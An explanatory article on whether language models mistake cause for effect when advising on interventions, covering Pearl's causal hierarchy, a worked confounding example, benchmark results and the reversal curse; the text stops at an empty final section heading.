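# Do Language Models Confuse Causal Direction When Recommending Interventions?

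## Why causal direction decides whether an action works

Causal direction refers to which of two causally related variables causes the other. Rain causes mud, so putting up a roof can reduce mud, but shoveling mud away won't reduce rain. Advice to act on one thing in order to change another is sound only if the first is a cause of the second.

People now often ask language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, what to change in order to sleep better, keep staff or reduce a fault rate. A model that mistakes the effect for the cause will recommend an action that won't achieve the goal. The recommendation may still sound plausible, because the two do occur together. Measuring how often models make this mistake requires precise terms, many of which come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

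### Seeing and doing

To intervene on a variable X, written do(X = x), is to set it to some value x from outside without otherwise interfering with the system. In *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014) say that X causes Y if there are at least two values of X for which forcing X to one rather than the other changes the probabilities of Y.

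The conditional probability P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among cases where X happens to equal x in observational data, meaning data from a system nobody has intervened on. P(Y | do(X = x)) is a different quantity, the probability of Y after somebody sets X to x.

A causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, helps explain why the two can differ. An effect is direct if it persists when every other variable in the diagram stays fixed. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes an intervention on X as removing every arrow that points into X, since whatever normally determines X no longer does. This removes any correlation between X and Y that came through those arrows and leaves only the influence X has on other variables.

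If X and Y are correlated, X may cause Y, Y may cause X, or each may cause the other. For example, warming melts sea ice, and having less ice to reflect sunlight causes more warming. X and Y may also share a common cause, called a confounder. Countries with more breeding pairs of storks have more human births, and Mooij and colleagues suggest land area as the obvious confounder, since a larger country has room for more storks and more people.

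The correlation may also come from how the cases were selected. A collider is a common effect of two variables, and selecting on it makes its causes correlate even if neither affects the other. Mooij and colleagues give the example of a mechanic who sees only cars that will not start. Either an empty battery or a broken starter can stop a car, so the cars in the workshop with a good battery are much more likely to have a broken starter. Across all cars the two faults are unrelated, and changing the condition of one part would not change the other.

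Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels. Association questions ask what we can infer from what we observe, such as what a doctor can infer about a disease from a symptom. Intervention questions ask what an action will do, such as whether aspirin will cure this headache. Counterfactual questions ask what would have happened otherwise, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped the headache. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) notes that intervention questions are typically about the future and counterfactual questions about the past. According to Pearl, answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. A shop cannot learn from its sales figures alone what doubling a price would do, because any earlier price rises happened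 under different market conditions.

Advice belongs to the level of intervention, so observational data can support it only with the help of an assumption about the causal graph. Suppose that X may affect Y and that a variable Z is their only confounder. Then

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | X = x, Z = z) × P(Z = z), summed over the values z.

For the storks, this means comparing births in countries with many storks to births in countries of the same area with few, then averaging over the areas. Everything on the right-hand side of the formula comes from observational data. The graph justifies using the formula, and Pearl notes that no data can confirm or refute the graph in this three-variable case.

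### A worked example: inspections and incidents

An invented case shows how far a correlation can mislead. A firm has many sites. From site to site the yearly number of safety incidents, I, has variance 4. Head office sends inspectors in response, two visits for each incident, and it adds or drops some visits for unrelated reasons, N, which also have variance 4. The number of inspections is then

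R = 2I + N.

Assume that I and N are independent, that both follow the Gaussian bell curve, and that the inspections have no effect at all on incidents. The rest is arithmetic:

- variance of R = 2² × 4 + 4 = 20
- covariance of I and R = 2 × 4 = 8
- correlation = 8 / √(4 × 20) ≈ 0.89
- slope when regressing I on R = 8 / 20 = 0.4

A correlation of 0.89 is very strong, and an insurer could use the slope to forecast incidents from inspections. If one site had 10 fewer inspections than another, the best guess is that it also had 4 fewer incidents.

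Cancelling inspections has zero effect on incidents, because it removes the arrow from I to R but doesn't change whatever produces incidents. A manager who mistakes inspections for the cause would read the slope as the result of an action and wrongly expect that cancelling 10 inspections would lead to 4 fewer incidents.

One might hope that a careful look at the records would expose the mistake. It cannot. Take the reversed model, in which inspections vary by themselves with variance 20 and drive incidents:

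I = 0.4R + e, where e is independent of R and has variance 0.8.

In this model the variance of I is 0.4² × 20 + 0.8 = 4, and the covariance of I and R is 0.4 × 20 = 8, as in the true model. A Gaussian distribution is fully determined by its means, variances and covariances, and the means can be matched too, so the two models assign the same probability to every possible data set. Mooij and colleagues give the general form of this reversal. Each equation accounts for 80% of the variance of its outcome, and the leftover variance is smaller in the reversed model (0.8 against 4) only because of the units. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) describes the same tie for Gaussian variables on a common scale, where likelihood, variance explained and regression coefficient are all equal in both directions.

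The models make different predictions only about interventions. If the firm prevents 5 incidents at a site by repairing its machines, the true model predicts 10 fewer inspections there, while the reversed model predicts no change.

Extra assumptions can make it possible to identify the causal direction from the data. This works if the relationship is linear and the variation is not Gaussian, and generally also if the relationship is curved and the noise is additive. In the linear Gaussian case, an analyst can still identify the direction if they know from outside the records that the two independent sources of variation have equal variances. The variances are 4 and 4 in the true model, but 20 and 0.8 in the reversed one.

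On real measurements, such methods do only moderately well. Mooij and colleagues collected 100 pairs of variables with a known causal direction, such as the altitude and mean temperature of weather stations. One of the best methods identified the right direction in 63% of them, plus or minus 10 points, compared with 50% for random guessing. Measuring more variables also helps, but it often leaves several causal graphs that fit the correlations equally well.

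### Four failures that look alike

Concluding that inspections cause incidents, when in fact incidents lead to inspections, is a direction error. People often confuse this with other mistakes that lead to different bad advice.

| Failure | What holds | What the model concludes | The bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction error | Incidents lead to inspections | Inspections lead to incidents | Cut inspections to have fewer incidents |
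| False causation | Large countries have more storks and more births | Storks bring births | Bring in storks to raise the birth rate |
| Sign error | A treatment lowers the chance of recovery | The treatment raises it | Give the treatment to everyone |
| Failure to recall in reverse order | Drug A is the remedy for disease B | Asked from the disease, the model finds no remedy | Do not look for a drug; there is none |

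A model makes a sign error when it has the right cause and effect but is wrong about whether the action raises or lowers the outcome. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic where this could easily happen. Physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. The outcome depends on the treatment and the patient's age, scaled from 0 to 1. Patients on treatment 0 recover if their age is below 0.4. Patients on treatment 1 recover if their age is below a somewhat lower threshold, which we will take to be 0.3.

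Nobody in the oldest fifth recovers, so the records show a recovery rate of 0% for treatment 0. For treatment 1 they show 0.3 / 0.8, or 37.5%. Anyone reading the records would pick treatment 1. Yet if the clinic gave every patient treatment 0, 40% would recover, and if it gave every patient treatment 1, 30% would. Age is a confounder here, and it is strong enough to turn the comparison upside down. (Simpson's paradox, in which a trend reverses once someone splits the records into groups, is a close relative.)

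An action based on a direction error or a false causation has no effect on the goal, so it wastes effort and may disturb other things. A sign error is worse because the action moves the goal in the wrong direction.

The failure to recall in reverse order differs from the others because it need not involve causation. Researchers call it the reversal curse. A model that has learned a fact in the form "A is B" cannot produce it when the question starts from B. *Causality for Large Language Models* (Wu, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) shows a similar lapse in OpenAI's GPT-4o. When asked which line of the American national anthem comes before "O say does that star-spangled banner yet wave", GPT-4o gave the line that comes after it. One line of an anthem does not cause another, so such lapses are not by themselves evidence that models confuse cause and effect.

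*Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) surveys studies in which models infer causal relations between events that have none, an error called causal hallucination. One explanation it gives is that writers mark causes with phrases such as "lead to" and "therefore" but seldom record that two events are unconnected. A model with this bias could still get the direction right in every causally related pair, but a test that mixes related and unrelated pairs and reports one accuracy figure would not show this.

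Direction errors, false causation and sign errors can all come from the same mistake, which is using observational evidence to answer a question about what an action would do. Geng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) call this mistake "rung collapse" in *CausalT5k*, because Pearl's levels are pictured as a ladder. They label reverse causation, confounding and collider bias as separate traps in their 5,147 test cases. On 1,360 cases where a correlation makes an unsupported causal claim tempting, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted the claim 17.3% of the time, and its much later GPT-5.2 accepted it 3.7% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 had the lowest rate, 1.5%. All of these models are older than the best ones of late 2026.

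This may not mean the problem is disappearing, because the right answer in all 1,360 cases was no. A model that rejected every causal claim would score perfectly. Claude Haiku 3.5 showed a similar tendency in a separate set of 100 cases, rejecting 96% of the invalid claims but also 60% of the valid ones. A model that does this when giving advice would avoid recommending most useless actions but would also miss many useful ones.

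### Where a language model gets a direction from

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of text to predict each word from the words before it. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model its general knowledge. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on feedback and on smaller, specially chosen data, which shapes how it answers and improves it at particular tasks (*International AI Safety Report*, 2025).

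In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) says the methods added to prediction training mostly harness the intelligence that training has already produced. One such addition that matters for causal questions is reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) credits them with particular gains in mathematics, coding and science.

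Next-word prediction makes no explicit reference to causes, and some researchers conclude that models trained this way are limited to association. According to *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), this limit provably applies to any system that learns only from observational data, which the paper says includes virtually all current language models. The paper attributes any apparent causal reasoning to regularities in the training text.

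The impossibility result holds for a learner that has seen only records of X and Y, as the inspections example shows. But language models also learn from text that includes reports of drug trials, repair manuals and statements that smoking causes cancer, many of them written by people who did intervene. A model can repeat such a finding without having run the trial, as a medical student does. The result still applies fully where nobody has written down the answer and the model has only the numbers.

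A model can arrive at a causal direction in more than one way. In the example of the firm with the inspections, it may recall that accidents lead to inspections, because many people have written this in its training text. *Large Language Models and Causal Inference in Collaboration* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports an argument by Zečević and colleagues that models only recite causal knowledge, without understanding it. Recitation would be enough for the firm, provided the recited direction is correct and holds at this firm.

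General knowledge about causal direction may not hold in the manager's case, and then the model has to infer the direction from the text it has been given. For example, the manager might mention that head office sends two inspectors after every incident, or that the visits follow a fixed calendar. Zhao and colleagues likewise distinguish general causal relations, such as smoking raising the risk of lung cancer, from particular ones, such as whether smoking caused this patient's cancer.

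If the manager sends only a spreadsheet of incidents and inspections, the model must infer the causal direction from the data. With Gaussian variables like the ones above, both directions will fit the data equally well.

The remaining way is to test. A model that can run experiments, or persuade the manager to run one, could pick sites at random and cancel 10 inspections at each. Picking at random keeps a site's incidents from affecting whether its inspections are cancelled. If inspections caused incidents at the rate of the regression slope, the chosen sites would have 4 fewer incidents each on average than the others. With ten sites in each group, the standard error of that difference is about 0.9, so the experiment would very probably settle the causal direction, which the spreadsheet could not do even with a million rows.

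## Recalling which of two things is the cause

The simplest test of what a language model knows about causal direction is to name two variables, such as altitude and temperature, and ask which causes the other. The model gets no measurements or text about them, so it has to rely on what it learned in training.

Testers ask this pairwise question in two ways. In a forced choice, they tell the model that one of the two variables causes the other and ask which. Random guessing gets half of the answers right. In a yes-or-no test, they ask separately whether altitude causes temperature and whether temperature causes altitude. The model can answer no to both, so this version also tests whether it can tell when two variables are unconnected.

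### The Tübingen pairs

The best-known result comes from *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues, 2023), which tested models on the Tübingen cause-effect pairs. Mooij and colleagues built this collection, which now has 108 pairs, to test statistical methods. Models were given the names of two variables and had to choose whether it was more likely that changing the first changes the second, or the reverse. OpenAI's GPT-4 got 97% right, 13 percentage points more than the best earlier method. One of the best methods in Mooij and colleagues' comparison got 63%.

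These scores measure different skills. A statistical method receives two unlabeled columns of numbers and must infer the causal direction from the shape of the data. GPT-4 received only the labels, and anyone who knows that mountaintops are cold can answer the altitude question correctly from those.

GPT-4 was also unusually accurate for its time. *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) tested many models on pairs of everyday events, using several styles of prompt. GPT-4 averaged 79.1%, but the median combination of model and prompt scored 54.1%, barely better than guessing.

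Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Parrots* that the makers of the collection of pairs do not guarantee that every causal direction in it is correct. One pair consists of the week of measurement and the protein content of a cow's milk. Nobody can intervene on the week, so a right answer about this pair is little evidence that a model could advise a dairy farmer.

### The causal parrots objection

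Zečević and colleagues' deeper objection is that a high score on such a test does not show causal understanding. They call language models "causal parrots" because a model can repeat an encyclopedia's statement that altitude affects temperature without using temperature measurements from different altitudes.

Zečević and colleagues conjecture that whenever a model answers a causal question correctly, it is reciting causal facts from its training text. They say they could not prove this, because they would have to trace the answers back to that text.

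Their own tests found the recitation inconsistent. They asked four models about every pair of variables in several small causal graphs, using five different wordings, and GPT-3's answers changed markedly with the wording. GPT-4 responded more sensibly to a textbook example in which an earthquake or a burglary sets off an alarm and two neighbours, John and Mary, phone the owner. It replied that it knew nothing about John or Mary and could not tell whether they would call, which is a reasonable answer when given only their names.

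The usual reply is that recited knowledge is still useful. Zečević and colleagues grant that models can give causal research a "head start". In *Using GPT-4 to guide causal machine learning* (Constantinou, 2024), people who compared causal graphs judged GPT-4's the most accurate, closely followed by those of domain experts. Graphs that algorithms had learned from data were rated far lower, often because they violated common sense. Judges who rely on common sense will favour a model trained on it, so this is weak evidence that GPT-4's graphs were right. But combining GPT-4 with the algorithms also brought the algorithms' graphs closer to those of the experts.

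However, if models mostly repeat their training text, they should fail where that text is sparse, contradictory or about a different situation. Users who want advice need to know whether models fail in these cases.

### What happens when the text runs out

To check whether a model is recalling causal direction from its training text, researchers need to know what that text contains. *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2024) counted causal statements in the public training text of two models, OLMo and BLOOM. "Smoking causes lung cancer" appears 13,652 times in OLMo's text, and "lung cancer causes smoking" 99 times. The study grouped cause-effect pairs by how often the correct statement appeared, and OLMo was more accurate on the more common pairs. The rank correlation between frequency and accuracy was 0.87 on one collection of pairs and 0.95 on another.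 Averaging within groups makes such correlations stronger than they would be across individual answers.

This correlation may arise because people write more often about causal relations that are easy to work out anyway. To test whether repetition itself matters, Feng and colleagues invented 100 causal relations between nonsense words such as "blaonge" and "goloneke", inserted each into training documents between 0 and 1,000 times, and trained OLMo further on them. Accuracy rose with the number of repetitions. In a second run, each correct statement appeared 1,000 times, and the researchers added up to 1,000 copies of its reverse. OLMo affirmed the correct direction less often as the number of reversed copies increased. Only repetition varied in these experiments, so it must have caused the change.

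That shows a small model reciting, but it doesn't show that models can only recite. Zečević and colleagues told GPT-4 that one imaginary thing causes another, which causes a third, and asked what followed. It answered all six questions about imaginary things correctly. It got two of the 15 questions overall wrong, both involving real things such as melting poles, and the researchers attribute these mistakes to GPT-4's use of outside knowledge. So GPT-4 could combine causal statements it had never read before, provided somebody supplied them.

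Models may also have memorised the tests. Kıcıman and colleagues showed GPT-4 part of the Tübingen data table, and it reproduced 61% of the rest. If it saw the table in training, it may have seen the answers too, so the 97% may be inflated.

Later studies checked for this with mixed results:

- *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025) compared graphs that a model drew from variable names alone with graphs it drew from fuller information. On a weather network called Hailfinder, names alone gave about 119 wrong, missing or reversed links, against 77 with the fuller information. A model that had memorised the graph should have managed with the names. On another network, Alarm, the gap was only 44 against 42.
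- *DMCD* (2026) asked its model to complete sentences from the papers behind its test graphs and to identify the papers from the variables. It found no evidence that memorised graphs explained its results.
- Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, checked 12 models on six graphs and flagged five of the 72 combinations. All five involved the same small medical graph, which was also the one the models did best on.

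None of these checks can distinguish recall from reasoning, because even if a model's training data doesn't include a particular graph, it may include many statements that smoking causes cancer.

### Gene pairs, and how evidence changes the answer

Genes offer a harder test, because experiments can establish causal directions that nobody has written about. In *Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Inference of Causal Structures in Biology*, Newsham, Kovačević and colleagues (2025) used data from experiments that suppressed one gene at a time in human leukaemia cells and recorded which other genes' activity changed. They then asked the small, 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 how probable it was that one gene affects another.

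Their first example was a pair in which the gene ATR affects CD47 but not the other way round. The answer depended heavily on what else was in the prompt:

| What the prompt added | Probability that ATR affects CD47 | Probability that CD47 affects ATR |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| The type of cancer | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| A general description of each gene | 0 | 0.02 |
| Passages describing the link | At least 0.75 | 0 |
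| A false sentence denying the link | 0 | 0 |
| Sentences that contradict each other | 0.75 | 0 |

Given only the gene names, Gemma favored the correct direction but gave any effect a low probability. Its answer got worse when it was given descriptions of ATR as helping to repair DNA and CD47 as helping cells stick together. In its written reasoning, it took these different functions as a sign that the genes were unconnected. A single false sentence reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero.

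Newsham and colleagues then tested the model on all 9,900 ordered pairs of 100 cancer genes. They measured how often it gave a randomly chosen causal pair a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-causal one, so guessing would score 0.5. Given only the genes' names, the model scored 0.587. With the best prompt, which added the type of cancer and the kind of measurement, it scored 0.625. Adding passages from the scientific literature to that prompt lowered the score to 0.567.

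Providing literature about the genes hurt performance. The researchers found no significant association between whether a pair appeared in the literature and whether the experiments showed an effect. The articles covered many kinds of cells and conditions, while the question was about only one kind of cell. The researchers expected larger models to do better than Gemma 2, and they probably would, but even larger models can't recall unpublished findings.

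Everyday causal relations depend on circumstances too. Whether rain causes flooding in a city, for example, depends on how heavy the rain is and how good the drains are. Feng and colleagues took relations that usually hold and gave models scenarios that were either favourable or unfavourable to them. In one set, OpenAI's GPT-4o affirmed the relation 69% of the time with no scenario, 92% with a favourable one and 27% with an unfavourable one. The answer should change with the circumstances, but this makes it only as good as the user's account of them. A manager who already believes that inspections cause incidents may describe the firm in a way that supports that belief.

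### Which way, and whether at all

A forced choice assumes that there is a causal link. People who ask for advice often don't know whether there is one. They have noticed that two things go together and want to know whether changing one will help with the other.

In *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model-Averaging for Causal Discovery*, Tench and Demeester (2026) asked a language model whether a causal link existed separately from which way it ran. They first used eight statistical algorithms to search for links in data generated from five published causal graphs. Where the algorithms disagreed, they consulted GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025. If half of the algorithms or fewer had found a link between two variables, they asked the model whether the two were causally related at all. If the algorithms disagreed about the direction, they asked which variable was the cause.

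| Subject of the graph | Right about direction | Right about whether a link exists |
|---|---|---|
| Causes of breathlessness | 100.0% | 68.4% |
| Football results | 100.0% | 91.7% |
| Property investment | 83.9% | 43.9% |
| Patient monitoring | 82.8% | 52.2% |
| Respiratory disease | 100.0% | 76.0% |
| Mean | 93.3% | 66.4% |

The model was better at direction on every graph. On property investment, a coin would have done better at telling whether a link existed.

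The figures for direction somewhat overstate how well the models do. Tench and Demeester left out one graph with meaningless variable names and another in which many arrows were not really causal, such as one from violence to age. Their prompts also gave hints, for example that a measurement cannot cause the bodily state it measures. Some of the errors about whether a causal path exists are also debatable. The patient-monitoring graph has no causal path between a kinked breathing tube and blood bypassing the working parts of the lung, but a doctor might reasonably expect one.

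Even so, the gap is large enough to matter for advice. Suppose users bring 100 correlated pairs to a model with these average accuracies, half of the pairs are causally linked, and the model is equally good at recognising linked and unlinked pairs. It would wrongly report a causal link in about 17 of the 50 unlinked pairs. It would recognise about 33 of the linked pairs but get the direction wrong in about 2 of those. Acting on either kind of error would have no effect on the user's goal, but false links would be about eight times as common as direction errors.

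But direction errors were much more common when Kumar and colleagues asked a different kind of question. They gave 12 models, all with freely downloadable weights and between 4 and 72 billion parameters, yes-or-no questions about whether one variable directly causes another. The models wrongly answered yes 36.0% of the time when the true link ran the other way, 40.0% when the effect was only indirect, through a third variable, and 28.2% for all other pairs without a direct link.

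The 36.0% rate for reversed links is high compared with how often the models said yes to links that were really there. On two medical graphs, Hepar2 and Munin1, the averages for smaller and larger models ranged from 47% to 59%, so a yes gave only modest information about direction. When the models affirmed a reversed link, they put their confidence at 80% or more in 84.6% of cases.

Mistaking an indirect effect for a direct one does little harm to advice. For example, stopping smoking protects against respiratory disease even if the effect runs through lung damage. Affirming a reversed link does harm, but reversed links were rare among the questions and produced only 10,644 of the roughly 712,000 wrong affirmations, or 1.5%. Most of the rest came from pairs with no causal path in the direction asked about. About 7% of those pairs have an indirect path running the other way, so they are direction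 errors too. False causation is still more common than reversal, partly because most pairs of variables in any large graph are unconnected. Kumar and colleagues add that the published graphs reflect their makers' choices, so some of the "wrong" links may be real.

Kumar and colleagues had four models choose among all three answers: the first variable causes the second, the second causes the first, or neither directly causes the other. On Munin1, which has 186 variables with cryptic names, the models still chose a direction for 13.2% to 91.0% of unlinked pairs, depending on the model. Two of the models never correctly chose the second variable as the cause, which suggests that the order of the names affected their answers.

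Asking the same question in several ways helped more. For the larger models, keeping only the links that a model affirmed in response to at least four of five prompts raised the share of correct ones from 25% to 33%. That is still low, but the check takes little effort and requires no knowledge of statistics.

### From pairs to an ordering

People who want to change something usually have more than two variables in mind. The obvious approach is to ask about every pair and assemble the answers into a causal graph. Vashishtha, Reddy and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Order*, explain why this goes wrong, using three variables:

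smoking → lung damage → respiratory disease

Even an expert who knows everything can give correct answers that produce a wrong causal graph. If asked whether smoking causes respiratory disease, the expert will correctly say yes, but that answer adds a direct arrow that the true graph doesn't have. Whether an effect is direct depends on which other variables are in the graph, and a question about two variables doesn't mention the others.

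A fallible expert can do worse by giving answers that form a cycle, in which every variable is a cause of every other. Suppose a model correctly labels smoking as a cause of lung damage and lung damage as a cause of respiratory disease, but wrongly labels respiratory disease as a cause of smoking. Each answer might seem plausible by itself, but someone could use the cycle to justify treating the disease in order to stop people smoking.

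Cycles appear quickly even when the individual answers are good. Let each forced choice be wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. The three answers form a cycle in two cases:

- only the answer about smoking and disease is wrong, with probability ε(1 − ε)²
- the other two answers are both wrong and that one is right, with probability ε²(1 − ε)

These probabilities add up to ε(1 − ε). At GPT-5 nano's average error rate of 6.7%, any three variables have about a 6.3% chance of forming a cycle. Ten variables contain 120 such triples, so if each variable affects all the later ones, we should expect between seven and eight three-way cycles.

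Vashishtha and colleagues propose asking instead for a causal order, a list in which causes come before their effects. In this example, the order is smoking, lung damage, respiratory disease. Arrows can only run down the list, so cycles are impossible. The expert who knows everything also gets full marks, because smoking comes before respiratory disease whether or not its effect is direct.

One way to get a causal order, a list that puts causes before their effects, is to ask a model about three variables at a time and tell it to avoid cycles among them. Each pair appears once with every other variable, so ten variables give eight answers per pair, and a vote decides the direction. This makes cycles less common, but the winning directions can still form a cycle across the whole set until they are converted into a list. With this method, two small models, Phi-3 and Llama-3 8B, produced more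 accurate orders than GPT-4 did when asked about two variables at a time.

A correct order is also enough, without a graph, to choose what to hold fixed when estimating an effect from data. If there are no hidden confounders, one can compare cases that are alike in every variable that comes before the supposed cause. To estimate the effect of lung damage on respiratory disease, for example, one would compare people with the same smoking history.

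A causal order does not show whether two variables are linked. A list that includes storks and births has to put one before the other, and if storks come first, a careless reader may take them for a cause of births. A list also cannot represent feedback, such as that between warming and melting sea ice. Either order leaves out one direction, and someone who wants to slow the melting needs to know about both.

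## The reversal curse and what it shows about causation

The questions in the last section named both variables, so the model only had to say which was the cause. People who want advice usually name just the outcome they want to change, and the model has to come up with the causes. It could miss some of them because of the reversal curse, which is the failure to recall "A is B" when asked about B.

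### Invented celebrities and real ones

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested models on facts that could not have been in their original training text. They had GPT-4 invent celebrity names and descriptions, paired these at random, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on short documents about the fictional celebrities. For 30 celebrities, every document gave the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For another 30, every document gave the description first. A further 30 appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to give GPT-3 a chance to learn that such facts can be reversed. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings.

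The researchers then asked about the celebrities whose facts had appeared in only one order.

| Order in training | Asked in the same order | Asked in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is low partly because the test required an exact match, which is harder for a long description than for a name. Where GPT-3 scored zero at producing the name from a description, it also gave the right name no higher a probability than a random name from the set. The result was the same at four model sizes, and a larger set of 40,000 documents did not help the smallest model.

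The failure concerns facts learned in training. A model can reverse a statement that is in its prompt. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a fact in the prompt and asked about it in reverse, it was almost always right, and even its smallest version scored at least 96%.

Berglund and colleagues also looked for the effect in facts about real people. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named the right parent 79% of the time. For the 1,573 parent-child pairs this produced, they then asked for a child of each parent. GPT-4 named the celebrity in 33% of cases, even though they counted an answer as right if it came up at least once in ten tries. It identified Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, for example, but could not name her son. Since the second question covered only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the other direction, the 33% should be compared with 100%,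 not 79%.

This is weaker evidence than the results for invented celebrities, because the researchers did not know what was in GPT-4's training text. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about private individuals, but versions of Meta's Llama without such training were much better at naming the parent than the child too.

### Why learning one order does not teach the other

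In next-word prediction, a model predicts each word using only the words before it. When it trains on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", it has to predict the title from the name but never the name from the title, because the title comes later.

A very small model shows the consequence exactly. Let w(A, B) be the strength with which the word A, once read, supports B as the next word. The model turns these strengths into probabilities:

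P(B after A) = exp w(A, B) / Σ exp w(A, C), summed over every word C in the vocabulary.

All the strengths start at zero, and the training text is just "A B". Each training step raises w(A, B) in proportion to 1 − P(B after A) and lowers w(A, C) for every other word C. With enough steps, P(B after A) approaches 1.

The model needs w(B, A) to answer the reverse question. That number is not in the formula for P(B after A), so changing it would not improve the prediction, and training leaves it at zero. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, the probability of A after B stays at one in 1,000 however long training lasts. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) prove this for a one-layer model in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, following earlier work by Zhu and colleagues.

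The forward predictions do contain the information needed for the reverse answer. Suppose there are 30 equally common names, and the model gives a certain description a probability of 0.5 after the right name and 0.001 after each of the other 29. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the right name given the description is

0.5 / (0.5 + 29 × 0.001) ≈ 0.95.

Anyone who tried all 30 names would easily find the right one. A model that answers at once does not try each name. It relies on what it has learned about what follows the description, and it has learned nothing about that.

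Ordinary statistics has the same limitation. *Exploring the reversal curse and other deductive logical reasoning* points out that even simple linear regression can show a reversal curse if someone applies the fitted weights blindly. In the firm inspection example, the slope is 0.4 for predicting incidents from inspections and 2 for predicting inspections from incidents. Nobody can calculate the second slope from the first without also knowing the variances.

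### Changing the training

If the training objective causes the failure, changing the objective should remove it. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* with GLM, a model that can learn either by predicting the next word or by filling in blanks using the text on both sides. They fine-tuned it on sentences about the invented celebrities that always put the name first, then asked it for the name from the description.

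| Model | Training | Right in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| GLM, 2 billion parameters | Filling blanks | 88% |
| GLM, 10 billion parameters | Filling blanks | 74% |
| GLM, both sizes | Next word | 0% |
| Llama, 7 and 13 billion parameters | Next word | 0% |

The GLM comparison is more informative because the model and the facts stayed the same and only the objective changed. Lv and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama to fill in blanks, and its score in the reverse direction rose by about 70 points.

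Another early remedy changed the training text but not the objective. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) proposed also training models on reversed text, so that the training data includes each fact in both orders. The paper suggests that the curse was hard to notice at first because the internet probably already contains the most common facts in both orders.

More recent work has studied masked diffusion models, which write by filling in blanks in any order. During training, the name in "Daphne Barrington is the director" may be blank, so the model learns to predict it from the description. Jeon and colleagues argue that this does not fully explain the models' success on reverse questions. In training the blank comes before the description, but in the reverse question it comes after, and learning to fill a blank in one position does not necessarily help with the other.

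They traced the transfer to two parts of the calculation. The support that a description B gives to a name A is

attention from the blank to B × stored strength of the link from B to A.

In most modern designs, position affects attention but not the stored strength of the link between words, so training on one order also strengthens the link for the reverse order. To test this, the researchers trained one-layer models on sequences of ten symbols and varied only how the models represent position. Accuracy in reverse was 11.5% when position affected the stored link, 43.1% with the usual modern method, and 99.8% with a method that preserves attention better. A comparable left-to-right model scored 0%.

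Full-sized models showed the same contrast after fine-tuning on parent-child pairs stated in only one order. The masked diffusion models LLaDA and Dream answered 44% to 54% of the reverse questions correctly. Qwen-3.5 4B, a small left-to-right model built for reasoning, got at least 99% right in the order it had learned and at most 3% in reverse. So masked diffusion reduces the curse but does not remove it. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) draws the same conclusion from recent analyses.

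Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, kept ordinary left-to-right training but added sentences that carry no information. Along with "the name of Alice's husband is Bob", the training data included statements that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice and that the name of Bob is Bob, but never that Bob's wife is Alice. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters then named the right wife about 50% of the time, compared with about 0% without the extra sentences.

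The method is fragile. The plainer sentence "the name of Alice is Alice" did not work at all. Accuracy was close to 100% when each name was a number that the model processes as a single unit, but about 10% for names such as Catalina, which it splits into three. The model also tended to learn the shortcut of repeating the name in the question, answering, for example, that Bob's wife was Bob.

### One fact or two

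A person who learns that Bob is Alice's husband has learned a single fact and can use it to name either spouse when given the other. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found little sign that the successful training methods produce anything similar in a model.

In one experiment, models were trained to fill in blanks, but the answer to the reverse question was never blanked out. Accuracy on reverse questions was 0% for all three sets of facts, compared with as much as 100% when models were trained with ordinary blanks. The models could answer in reverse only if they had practised predicting that answer.

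The researchers also compared the models' internal activity when recalling a fact in each direction. The two patterns were far apart, though they should have been close together if a model had stored one fact. A simple classifier also failed to find a characteristic step from a fact to its reverse. In one type of model, it could not distinguish that step from a step to an unrelated fact, and in another, it could not distinguish it from a step to a different fact about the same item. The classifier could detect only linear patterns, so a more complicated link may exist. Still, the results fit a model storing two separate entries better than one storing a single shared fact.

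Storing the two directions as separate entries also matters when developers correct a model. According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, an edit can change a model's answer in one direction while leaving the reverse answer as it was. If a developer corrects a model's list of a drug's side effects, the model may still give its old answer when asked what causes one of those symptoms.

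### How much of the problem remains

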